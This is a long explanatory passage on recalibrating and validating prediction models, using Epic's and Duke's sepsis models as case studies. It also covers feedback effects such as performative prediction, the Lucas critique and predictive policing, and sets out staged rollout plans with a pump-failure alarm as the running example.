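Shifting the intercept means choosing a and keeping b at 1. Suppose a hospital's forecasts of a complication average 12%, but only 6% of its patients have it. The log-odds of 12% are −1.99 and those of 6% are −2.75, so the hospital lowers the log-odds of every forecast by about 0.76. A forecast of 30% then goes from log-odds of −0.85 to −1.61, which is a probability of about 17%.

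This shift is approximate because log-odds don't average the way probabilities do. If a third of the patients have forecasts of 30% and the rest have forecasts of 3%, the average is 12%. The shift changes these forecasts to 16.7% and 1.4%, which average 6.5%, still slightly too high. Software can find the exact shift by trying values until the average forecast matches the observed frequency. Here the exact shift is −0.86, which changes the 30% forecast to 15%.

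Estimating one number takes some data, though not much. If 60 of 1,000 patients have the complication, the true frequency is probably between 5% and 8%, so forecasts that average 12% are clearly too high. If 6 of 100 patients have it, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, and the forecasts may need no correction.

A shift alone can't correct forecasts that are wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the complication occurs in 5% of patients with a forecast of 2%, and in 25% of patients with a forecast of 40%. Setting b to 0.53 and a to −0.88 corrects both forecasts. Forecasts become too extreme like this when a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data.

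As long as b is positive, none of the first three steps can raise the AUROC. Refitting and retraining can, but with dozens of inputs and few local events, the model may instead fit chance patterns in the new hospital's data. Both also produce a new predictor, which needs its own held-out test because evidence about the old one no longer applies.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis prediction models show how much these choices matter. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

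Epic Systems, whose medical record software has about 40% of the American inpatient market, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of an outcome. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses, medications and procedures. Epic fitted the weights to data from three health care organizations and gave every hospital the same ones. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

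Epic's definition of the outcome caused problems later, as Karandeep Singh, who worked on several evaluations of the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Billing habits vary between hospitals, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. Version 1 was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis rather than when patients would develop it.

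Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of federal agencies. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Because 12% of the alerts were correct, staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

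According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the study's threshold was low and that a higher one would produce fewer false positives. That is true, but raising the threshold can only reduce the number of cases caught, and the model already missed two in three at the study's threshold. Epic makes a stronger point in its own *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, which advises hospitals that predictive models need analysis and tuning in their local context. Singh thought the two analyses differed in how they defined sepsis and when it began, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

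### Inputs that record clinicians' own suspicions

Version 1 counts antibiotics among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They took the highest score in each stay, first from all scores and then only from those before certain events. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

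| Scores included | AUROC | Cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Before any such order, when a warning could still have alerted them, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

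Some of the drop occurs because hospitals have less information about patients early in their stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no inputs that depended on clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The lack of early information may therefore account for more of the decline than the inputs that record clinicians' suspicion.

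Orders can be useful inputs, depending on the purpose of the forecast. In the study of weekday and weekend admissions, the pattern of test orders helped a model predict death. But a sepsis alert is supposed to prompt the orders, so it has to work before clinicians place them.

No change of threshold, intercept or slope could have repaired this, because the fault was in how the model ranked patients. Even refitting the same inputs to Michigan's data would probably have given antibiotics a large weight again if onset was still defined as the time when a clinician intervened, so Epic had to change the definition of the outcome.

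### Version 1 across many hospitals

Other sites had results similar to Michigan's. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the outside evaluations of several Epic models. Their figures for the sepsis model come from studies of version 1.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
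|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model kept its AUROC, perhaps because hospitals record deaths and transfers to intensive care in much the same way. The end-of-life figure partly reflects who the patients were, since its two lowest results, 0.71 and 0.73, came from people with cancer, who are more alike and so harder to rank by risk.

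For sepsis, the pooled AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The prediction interval for one more hospital, calculated from the review's 11 results in the same way as for the sixth plant, is about 0.50 to 0.79, which ranges from no better than chance to fairly good. Even this range rests on less evidence than the total of 922,754 patients suggests, because two of the three studies cover overlapping periods at Michigan.

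The other nine results come from a network of hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If they are right, recalibration can't remove the difference in AUROC between hospitals.

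### The second version and local training

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also changed the outcome to Sepsis-3, a research definition based on organ damage together with cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals can train version 2 on their own records. Epic fixes the inputs and the model type, while the hospital's data determine the trees, so local training falls between refitting and retraining.

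*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
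|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. At the same sensitivity, version 1's precision was 7% to 14%. Its AUROCs here ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, higher than the 0.63 from 2021, partly because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different. Comparing version 2's results with the 2021 figure would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

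Even after training a model locally, a hospital can't simply reuse another hospital's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have caught more cases at Emory but also produced more alerts. The scores aren't probabilities, so a hospital that wants to report a patient's risk has to use its own outcomes to estimate how scores convert to probabilities.

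The sensitivity of 60% also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

Version 2 seems to rely less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. But the hospitals were already acting on the alerts, which may have changed the orders that define sepsis.

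### Changing only the definition of sepsis

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the sepsis definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, using Sepsis-3 as the outcome. They ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores, and evaluated the same scores against three definitions.

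| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst of the four health systems. The model ranked patients better on a different definition than on the one it was trained on. The study's version of SEP-1 may be easier to predict because it relies on signs such as temperature and heart rate, which are close to the model's inputs. Alerts were most precise for Sepsis-3, the most common of the three outcomes.

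The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Including them makes ranking easier. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUROCs use one number per patient, usually the highest score before sepsis or discharge. A longer stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances of a false alarm. If each score had an independent 1-in-500 chance of crossing the threshold, about 2% of these patients would have a false alarm after 11 scores, and about 17% after 93. Real scores for one patient are far from independent, but this effect may be one reason Michigan's AUROC was lower than MetroHealth's. It can't be the only reason, because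 Michigan also did worse when the researchers evaluated every prediction separately.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 as Epic supplies it, without local training. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when scored by patient, and 14.5% of its alerts were right. When it was scored by prediction, with eight hours for sepsis to follow, the AUROC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 in a simulation where staff muted the alerts for eight hours after each one, because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been right.

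Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual evaluation by patient is biased. Their version used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, so it did not count earlier false alerts. For patients without sepsis, a false alert at any time counted, but half of them left within five hours.

Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found in 2026 for predictions of sepsis within four hours. Lack of local training may explain part of the difference, but so may the method of calculation. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results over the hours. Most sepsis began early, when scores were also highest, and this pattern raises the result when a calculation pools all hours.

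### A model that kept its accuracy without retraining

Duke University's Sepsis Watch provides the main evidence for transfer. Duke trained this model, a recurrent neural network like the river-forecasting one, on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four emergency departments. In earlier tests at Duke, its AUROC was 0.88, and 0.94 on patients from a later period.

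Although the model ranked patients well at Summa, the health system still had to choose an alert threshold. At its largest emergency department, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught nearly every case but produced 147 alerts a day, with 47 alerts for each true case. A threshold of 0.6 would have caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day, one in five of them correct, but it would also have cut the average warning time from 7.1 hours to 4.2. A hospital can change the threshold without changing the model, and Valan and colleagues recommend choosing it in a silent trial with front-line staff.

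### What could explain the difference

The evaluations of Sepsis Watch and Epic's model differ in too many ways to show that Sepsis Watch is better. All the Summa patients came through emergency departments, and the researchers used only their first 36 hours. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's model predicted sepsis within eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch's AUROC might also be lower for patients who have been in hospital for a week.

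Valan and colleagues also kept the definition of sepsis that Duke had used in training, so the model's task was the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. Version 1's task at Michigan differed from the one it was trained on. Duke's definition is similar to SEP-1, on which version 2 reached 0.94, but Duke's also requires a blood culture order. The Summa evaluation ran until patients met the criteria for sepsis, rather than stopping at the first sign of treatment. Sepsis Watch uses medications as inputs, so its AUROC could be lower if measured only before clinicians suspected sepsis. An independent test would also be useful because most of the evaluators worked at Duke.

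The effect of model type is hard to judge for similar reasons. Epic changed the model type and the outcome and added the option of local training all at once, so we can't tell which change made version 2 clearly better than version 1.

A model can reach a high AUROC per patient without local training. Sepsis Watch did so at Summa, and version 2 reached 0.86 in the study by Tuttle and colleagues. Local training may still help. Valan and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose AUROC was 0.84 in the hospitals that supplied its data and 0.76 elsewhere. Training on a small sample from the new hospital recovered part of the loss. For version 2, none of these studies compared the supplied and locally trained models on the same patients, and Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how the model performs without local training because all four of their sites had used it.

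A hospital with its own records can make that comparison by running the supplied model, a recalibrated copy and a locally trained model on the same later patients. It should use one definition of sepsis for all three and count only the scores from before the first relevant order. If the locally trained model ranks patients hardly any better than the supplied one, a new threshold and a recalibration will do nearly as well for much less work. If all three rank patients poorly at that stage, the hospital needs different inputs or a different outcome.

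## Find out whether predictions change the outcome

Once a hospital starts acting on a sepsis model's alerts, its records no longer show what would have happened without them. Some flagged patients get antibiotics early and never develop the sepsis the model predicted. This is an example of feedback, which occurs when the actions a deployed predictor prompts change the outcomes or data that people later use to judge or retrain it. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that, similarly, a forecast that the price of oil will rise by $20 next week can start a rush to buy that pushes the price up at once.

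### How a forecast can affect its own data

A bank's forecasts of which borrowers will default can create feedback in several ways. The bank may charge applicants with a high forecast risk more interest, and the larger payments make them more likely to default. Applicants may also adapt to the rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions customers who change their payment patterns to get a better score. If this doesn't make them more likely to repay, the same inputs now go with a higher risk, which is a conditional shift.

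The bank's records are also selective, because it only finds out whether applicants repay if it lends to them. When it retrains the model on these records, any distortion from interest rates, adaptation or missing applicants passes into the next model.

Feedback can push outcomes towards the forecast or away from it. A forecast that a borrower will default can be self-fulfilling if it leads the lender to charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives hospital readmission as a self-negating case: a patient who is forecast to be at high risk of returning gets extra follow-up care, and so doesn't return. The review also separates drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Both can change a model's accuracy, so you can't tell from a drop in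 accuracy which one is responsible.

### An alarm that looks worse because it works

Predictions can change outcomes in engineering too. At plant B, the alarm sounds for 585 of 10,000 pumps, including 90 of the 100 that are about to fail. Suppose mechanics inspect every pump that sets off the alarm, and their repairs prevent 80% of those 90 failures. The maintenance log then contains 72 fewer failures than it would have without the repairs.

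| | Pump fails | Pump keeps running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 567 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 28 | 9,972 | 10,000 |

Observed precision falls from 15.4% to 3.1% (18 out of 585). Observed sensitivity, the share of recorded failures that the alarm caught, falls from 90% to 64% (18 out of 28). Yet the alarm responds to worn bearings exactly as before, and the plant has 72% fewer breakdowns. Better repairs would lower observed precision and sensitivity further, to zero if they averted every failure the alarm caught.

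A new predictor trained on this log would assign a 3.1% risk to the alarming readings. That is correct for pumps that mechanics inspect and repair, but far too low for pumps they leave alone. Recalibrating the old predictor on this log would cause the same error. The new predictor would also give more weight to whatever the 10 missed failures have in common, because they now make up 36% of recorded failures instead of 10%.

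Suppose the plant inspects a pump only when its forecast risk is above 10%. After retraining, the forecast for the alarming readings is 3.1%, so the inspections stop and all 100 pumps fail. The next retraining raises the forecast back to 15.4%, and the inspections resume. The plant would alternate between good and bad years even though its pumps hadn't changed.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe the medical equivalent. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and clinicians prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. Because the treatment worked, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and staff may stop trusting it.

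### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described the problem in an early, general form. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas argued that the relationships in these models come from people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect, so changing the policy changes the relationships. A model that forecasts well under the old policy can therefore be wrong about a new one.

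His example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. When sellers see the price of their goods rise, they can't immediately tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices have risen. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. In simplified form,

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Say k is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal, so a model fitted to past data predicts higher output when inflation is higher. But if a government keeps inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears.

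Lucas noted that forecasters shifted the intercepts of their equations when their recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low, much as a hospital recalibrates a risk score. He accepted that this kept their short-term forecasts accurate, but denied that the accuracy was evidence about the effects of a new policy.

If people act on a predictor, deploying it is a change of policy. The failure rate at a given vibration reading depends on when mechanics inspect the pumps, and the alarm changes that. Lucas's particular mechanism doesn't apply to the pumps, because it works through people's expectations. Lucas was more hopeful about policies that follow fixed, well-understood rules, because economists can study how people responded to such rules in the past. Similarly, the engineers can more easily estimate the alarm's effect if mechanics follow a written rule for responding to it.

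### Stable and optimal predictors

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced performative prediction, a mathematical framework for feedback. A predictor's parameters, θ, are the numbers that fitting determines. The distribution map D(θ) gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes once the predictor with those parameters is in use. The performative risk of θ is that predictor's expected loss on D(θ).

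A predictor is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any predictor on the data that its own deployment produces, so refitting it to those data gives the same predictor again. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a predictor's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. Stability therefore compares all predictors on the same data, while optimality judges each one on different data.

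Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the predictor. Moving the parameters by a distance r moves the distribution by at most εr. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters by r changes the slope of the loss by at least γr.
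- β is the sensitivity of that slope to the data. Moving a case by r changes the slope of its loss by at most βr.

The reason is that two predictors a distance r apart produce data that differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the expected losses on the two sets of data differ by at most βεr. Since each slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two refitted predictors are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings them closer together.

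For example, suppose a shop forecasts daily sales of θ and promotes the product accordingly, so average sales become 10 + 0.5θ. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, and ε is 0.5 if promotion shifts sales without changing their spread. If the shop first forecasts 0, it sells 10 on average, so it raises its forecast to 10. Average sales then rise to 15, then 17.5, and the forecasts approach 20, where they match average sales. The gap to 20 halves with each update. If average sales were 10 + 1.5θ, the forecasts would be 0, 10, 25 and 47.5, and would keep growing.

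A stable forecast isn't necessarily optimal. Suppose average sales are again 10 + 0.5θ, but promotion also makes them less predictable, so that their variance equals θ. The expected squared error is then

(10 − 0.5θ)² + θ

This equals 20 at the stable forecast of 20, but only 19 at a forecast of 18. Retraining would not settle at 18, because average sales would then be 19 and the shop would raise its forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable predictors can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which searching for the optimum directly is practical. Optimality is also harder to confirm than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking stability takes data from one deployment, while checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other candidate.

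Even the optimal forecast may not be what the shop wants, because performative risk only measures forecasting error. A forecast of 18 is more accurate than one of 20, but it leads to fewer sales.

### Outside drift, strong feedback and thresholds

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of this theory. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) lets a share α of the data come from a source the predictor doesn't affect. The condition for convergence becomes (1 − α)ε < γ/β, so the outside data can stabilize retraining. Suppose half the shop's customers never see its promotions and buy 10 on average, while the others buy 10 + 1.5θ. Average sales are then 10 + 0.75θ, and the forecasts settle at 40 instead of growing without limit. If the outside demand changes over time, the stable point moves with it. Retraining can follow slow changes, but it works poorly when demand fluctuates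 quickly, because each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what retraining converges to when feedback is strong. It assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the predictor, plus a multiple of the forecast. With a large enough penalty on big forecasts, retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however strong the feedback. For example, if average sales are 10 + 1.5θ, where θ is the forecast, a suitable penalty makes each new forecast half the average sales. The forecasts then converge to 20, but at that forecast the shop sells 40 on average, so the forecasts are stable but badly calibrated.

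The penalty preserves the ranking of products by underlying demand if forecasts affect all their sales equally, but the ranking can change if the effects differ. Suppose that, given a forecast θ, one product sells 10 + 0.2θ and another sells 8 + 0.5θ. Their stable forecasts without a penalty are 12.5 and 16, so the product with lower underlying demand ranks higher. Hardt's formulas allow the effect of forecasts to differ between products.

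He also shows how to use two rounds of retraining to measure the strength of feedback. The shop's forecast rose from 0 to 10 and then to 15, so the strength is 5/10 = 0.5. The shop can then calculate the stable forecast as 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 without further retraining. This works only if the feedback doesn't vary over time.

Thresholds cause a different problem. The original theory assumes that a small change in the predictor changes the data only slightly. At plant B, only a forecast above 10% triggers an inspection, so a tiny increase in the forecast past that point cuts the failure rate from 15.4% to 3.1%. As a result, no single forecast for the alarming pumps is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that such jumps occur whenever doctors or schools act on a threshold.

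Their solution is to choose at random among several predictors. For convex losses, they prove that a stable mixture always exists, and that an institution can find one after a number of deployments roughly proportional to

number of parameters × log(1/tolerance)

where the tolerance is how much refitting could still reduce the loss. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/tolerance. This matters to organisations that collect plenty of data but can only replace a model a few times a year.

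The pump example shows why stability is a limited goal. Suppose the plant chooses between two predictors, one giving the pumps that set off the alarm a forecast just above 10% and the other just below. If it uses the higher forecast 44% of the time, these pumps fail at an average rate of 10%, so refitting would change almost nothing. But repairs would avert only about 32 failures, compared with 72 if mechanics inspected all of these pumps.

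### Models that harm patients but remain accurate

The pump alarm looks worse after deployment because it helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse, a harmful model that still looks accurate after deployment. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer dying cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with good forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

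Some invented figures show what happens to the AUROC. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours. Of these, 60% survive six months with radiotherapy and 55% without it. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
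| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only, as the model suggests | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 55% | 40% | 47.5% | 0.58 |

The model's policy has the lowest survival. It also has the highest AUROC, because withholding treatment widens the gap between the groups. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would save more lives and spare just as many patients the side effects, but it would lower the model's AUROC.

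Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that deploying a predictor can harm patients without lowering its AUROC, in a simple setting with two groups of patients where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors now reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the AUROC can't fall. This change harms patients if doctors used to treat everyone, because those with poor forecasts lose a treatment that would have helped them. If doctors used to treat no one, the change benefits patients, yet the AUROC could rise just as much. In the researchers' simulations, harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

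In the example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because a model fitted to the old records forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But the check can't distinguish harm from benefit. The researchers also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved treatment decisions, because either no group's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose calibration on new outcomes.

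These results don't cover models with many inputs or hospitals where treatment already varied between patients. The central warning still holds, because one example is enough to show that a high AUROC after deployment doesn't prove a model is safe.

Retraining can make a harmful forecast permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of surviving. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model forecasts 0% survival for similar patients. If none of them can survive without ECMO, that forecast is perfectly calibrated and performatively stable. Even if better machines would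 now save many of these patients, the hospital couldn't learn this from its records.

### Predictive policing and selective records

Feedback can distort a predictor's data without changing the outcome. Police departments use records of past crime to decide where to patrol, and officers record more crime in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves that, in a mathematical model of this process, software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of true crime rates.

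As a simplified example, suppose two districts have equal crime rates, but 60% of past records come from the first. If patrols follow last year's records, the first district gets 60% of the patrols and again produces 60% of the records, so the imbalance never corrects itself. Now suppose the districts start with equal patrols, but crime is 10% more common in the first. The ratio of the first district's patrols to the second's grows by a factor of 1.1 every year. After ten years the first district has 72% of the patrols, and after thirty it has 95%, though it has only 52% of the crime.

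Dividing the recorded crimes by the hours of patrol would recover the true ratio in this illustration, as long as both districts get some patrols. Ensign and colleagues likewise show that changing the software's inputs lets it learn the true rates in their model. Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop but don't remove it entirely.

According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that PredPol, a widely used commercial policing program, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The chapter adds that arrests there then become training data. This supports the claim that biased records lead to biased forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about how much repeated retraining adds to that bias in a real city. That depends on how many crimes are discovered only through patrols.

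### Randomized and staggered rollout

The most reliable way to find out whether a predictor helps is to randomly assign who uses it and compare outcomes rather than forecasting errors. Researchers usually randomize whole wards or hospitals, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may treat the others differently too. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend this kind of trial.

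Randomizing groups increases the number of patients required by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomizes individuals. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

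In a staggered rollout, every ward eventually gets the model, but each starts on a randomly chosen date. Analysts compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. This is fairer than comparing one ward before and after, because a new treatment or a bad flu season could explain the difference. However, the rollout takes longer, and the comparison ends once every ward has the model.

### Held-back cases and recorded actions

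An organization that has already deployed a predictor can withhold its response in a small random sample of cases. Suppose plant B's mechanics skip inspection for 60 of the 585 alarms, chosen at random. About nine of these pumps will fail, which correctly suggests that readings that trigger an alarm carry about a 15% risk of failure without inspection. For retraining, the engineers can drop the inspected alarms and give each of the 60 pumps a weight of about ten.

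Withholding the inspections allows about seven breakdowns that they would have prevented. The estimate is also imprecise, since nine failures out of 60 are compatible with a true risk from about 8% to 26%. In medicine, withholding an effective treatment for this purpose would usually be unacceptable. A hospital can instead hide the score for some patients and let clinicians treat them as they normally would, although those patients then lose any benefit of the alerts.

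Keeping a record of actions is cheaper. If the engineers log whether a mechanic inspected the pump, what the mechanic found and what was repaired, the 72 averted failures no longer look like false alarms. The engineers still can't count every repair as an averted failure, because some of the replaced bearings would have lasted. Balcarcel and colleagues also advise measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. Poor apparent accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success if staff usually act on the forecasts than if they ignore them.

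### Forecasting the outcome under a stated action

A predictor can also forecast what will happen under each possible action. For pumps that set off the alarm, the engineers would report a 15.4% risk if mechanics leave the pump alone and a 3.1% risk if they inspect it. Inspecting more pumps doesn't make either forecast out of date, as long as inspections work as well as before. Comparing the two forecasts also shows the benefit of acting, which a single forecast can't show. ECMO benefits a patient more if it raises their chance of survival from zero to 9% than if it raises it from 60% to 65%.

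The right data is hard to get. Mechanics may have inspected the pumps that sounded worst, so inspected pumps could have failed more often even if inspections help. To correct for this, the engineers need either randomized inspections or records of everything that influenced both the decision to inspect and the risk of failure. They also need examples of both inspected and uninspected pumps for each kind of reading.

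In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note that performative prediction considers only deployed predictors, so it can't express the effect of deploying a predictor rather than not deploying one. They propose forecasting what would happen if the organization didn't use the system. Under their assumptions, analysts can keep this forecast stable by combining outcomes recorded during deployment with other variables recorded without the system.

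At plant B, the engineers could first record every inspection and repair, then skip randomly chosen inspections of pumps that have a spare beside them, where a breakdown would do little harm. The results would apply to the other pumps only if they fail in the same way.

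## Launch in stages, monitor and withdraw

An alarm that did well at five plants may still fail at the sixth, so engineers can launch it in stages to find out while few people depend on it. In silent running, the alarm makes forecasts that nobody acts on, and mechanics continue their routine inspections. In limited use, mechanics act on the alarm in one part of the plant, and in full use they act on it everywhere.

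Before the launch, the engineers write down which results would let the alarm go on to the next stage and which would lead them to restrict or withdraw it. If about two pumps fail each week at plant B, the plan might look like this.

| Stage | Go on if | Restrict or withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, about 15 weeks | The alarm sounds before at least 24 of the first 30 failures | It sounds before fewer than 24 |
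| Limited use, in one hall | At least 10 of the first 100 inspections find a worn bearing | Fewer than 10 do, or mechanics can't keep up |
| Full use | Breakdowns stay well below their old level | They return to the old level for three months |

An alarm that catches 90% of failures has a 97% chance of passing the first test, but one that catches only 70% still has a 16% chance. Waiting for 100 failures and requiring the alarm to catch 80 would cut the weaker alarm's chance of passing to about 2%, but it would take nearly a year, during which pumps would break down after correct alarms that nobody saw.

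Silent running gives the cleanest measure of accuracy because the forecasts can't yet change the outcomes. It also exposes practical faults, such as readings that arrive too late to be useful. Engineers can see how mechanics respond to the alarm only once it is in limited use. If they choose the first hall at random from a large enough number of halls, they can also estimate how many breakdowns the alarm prevents.

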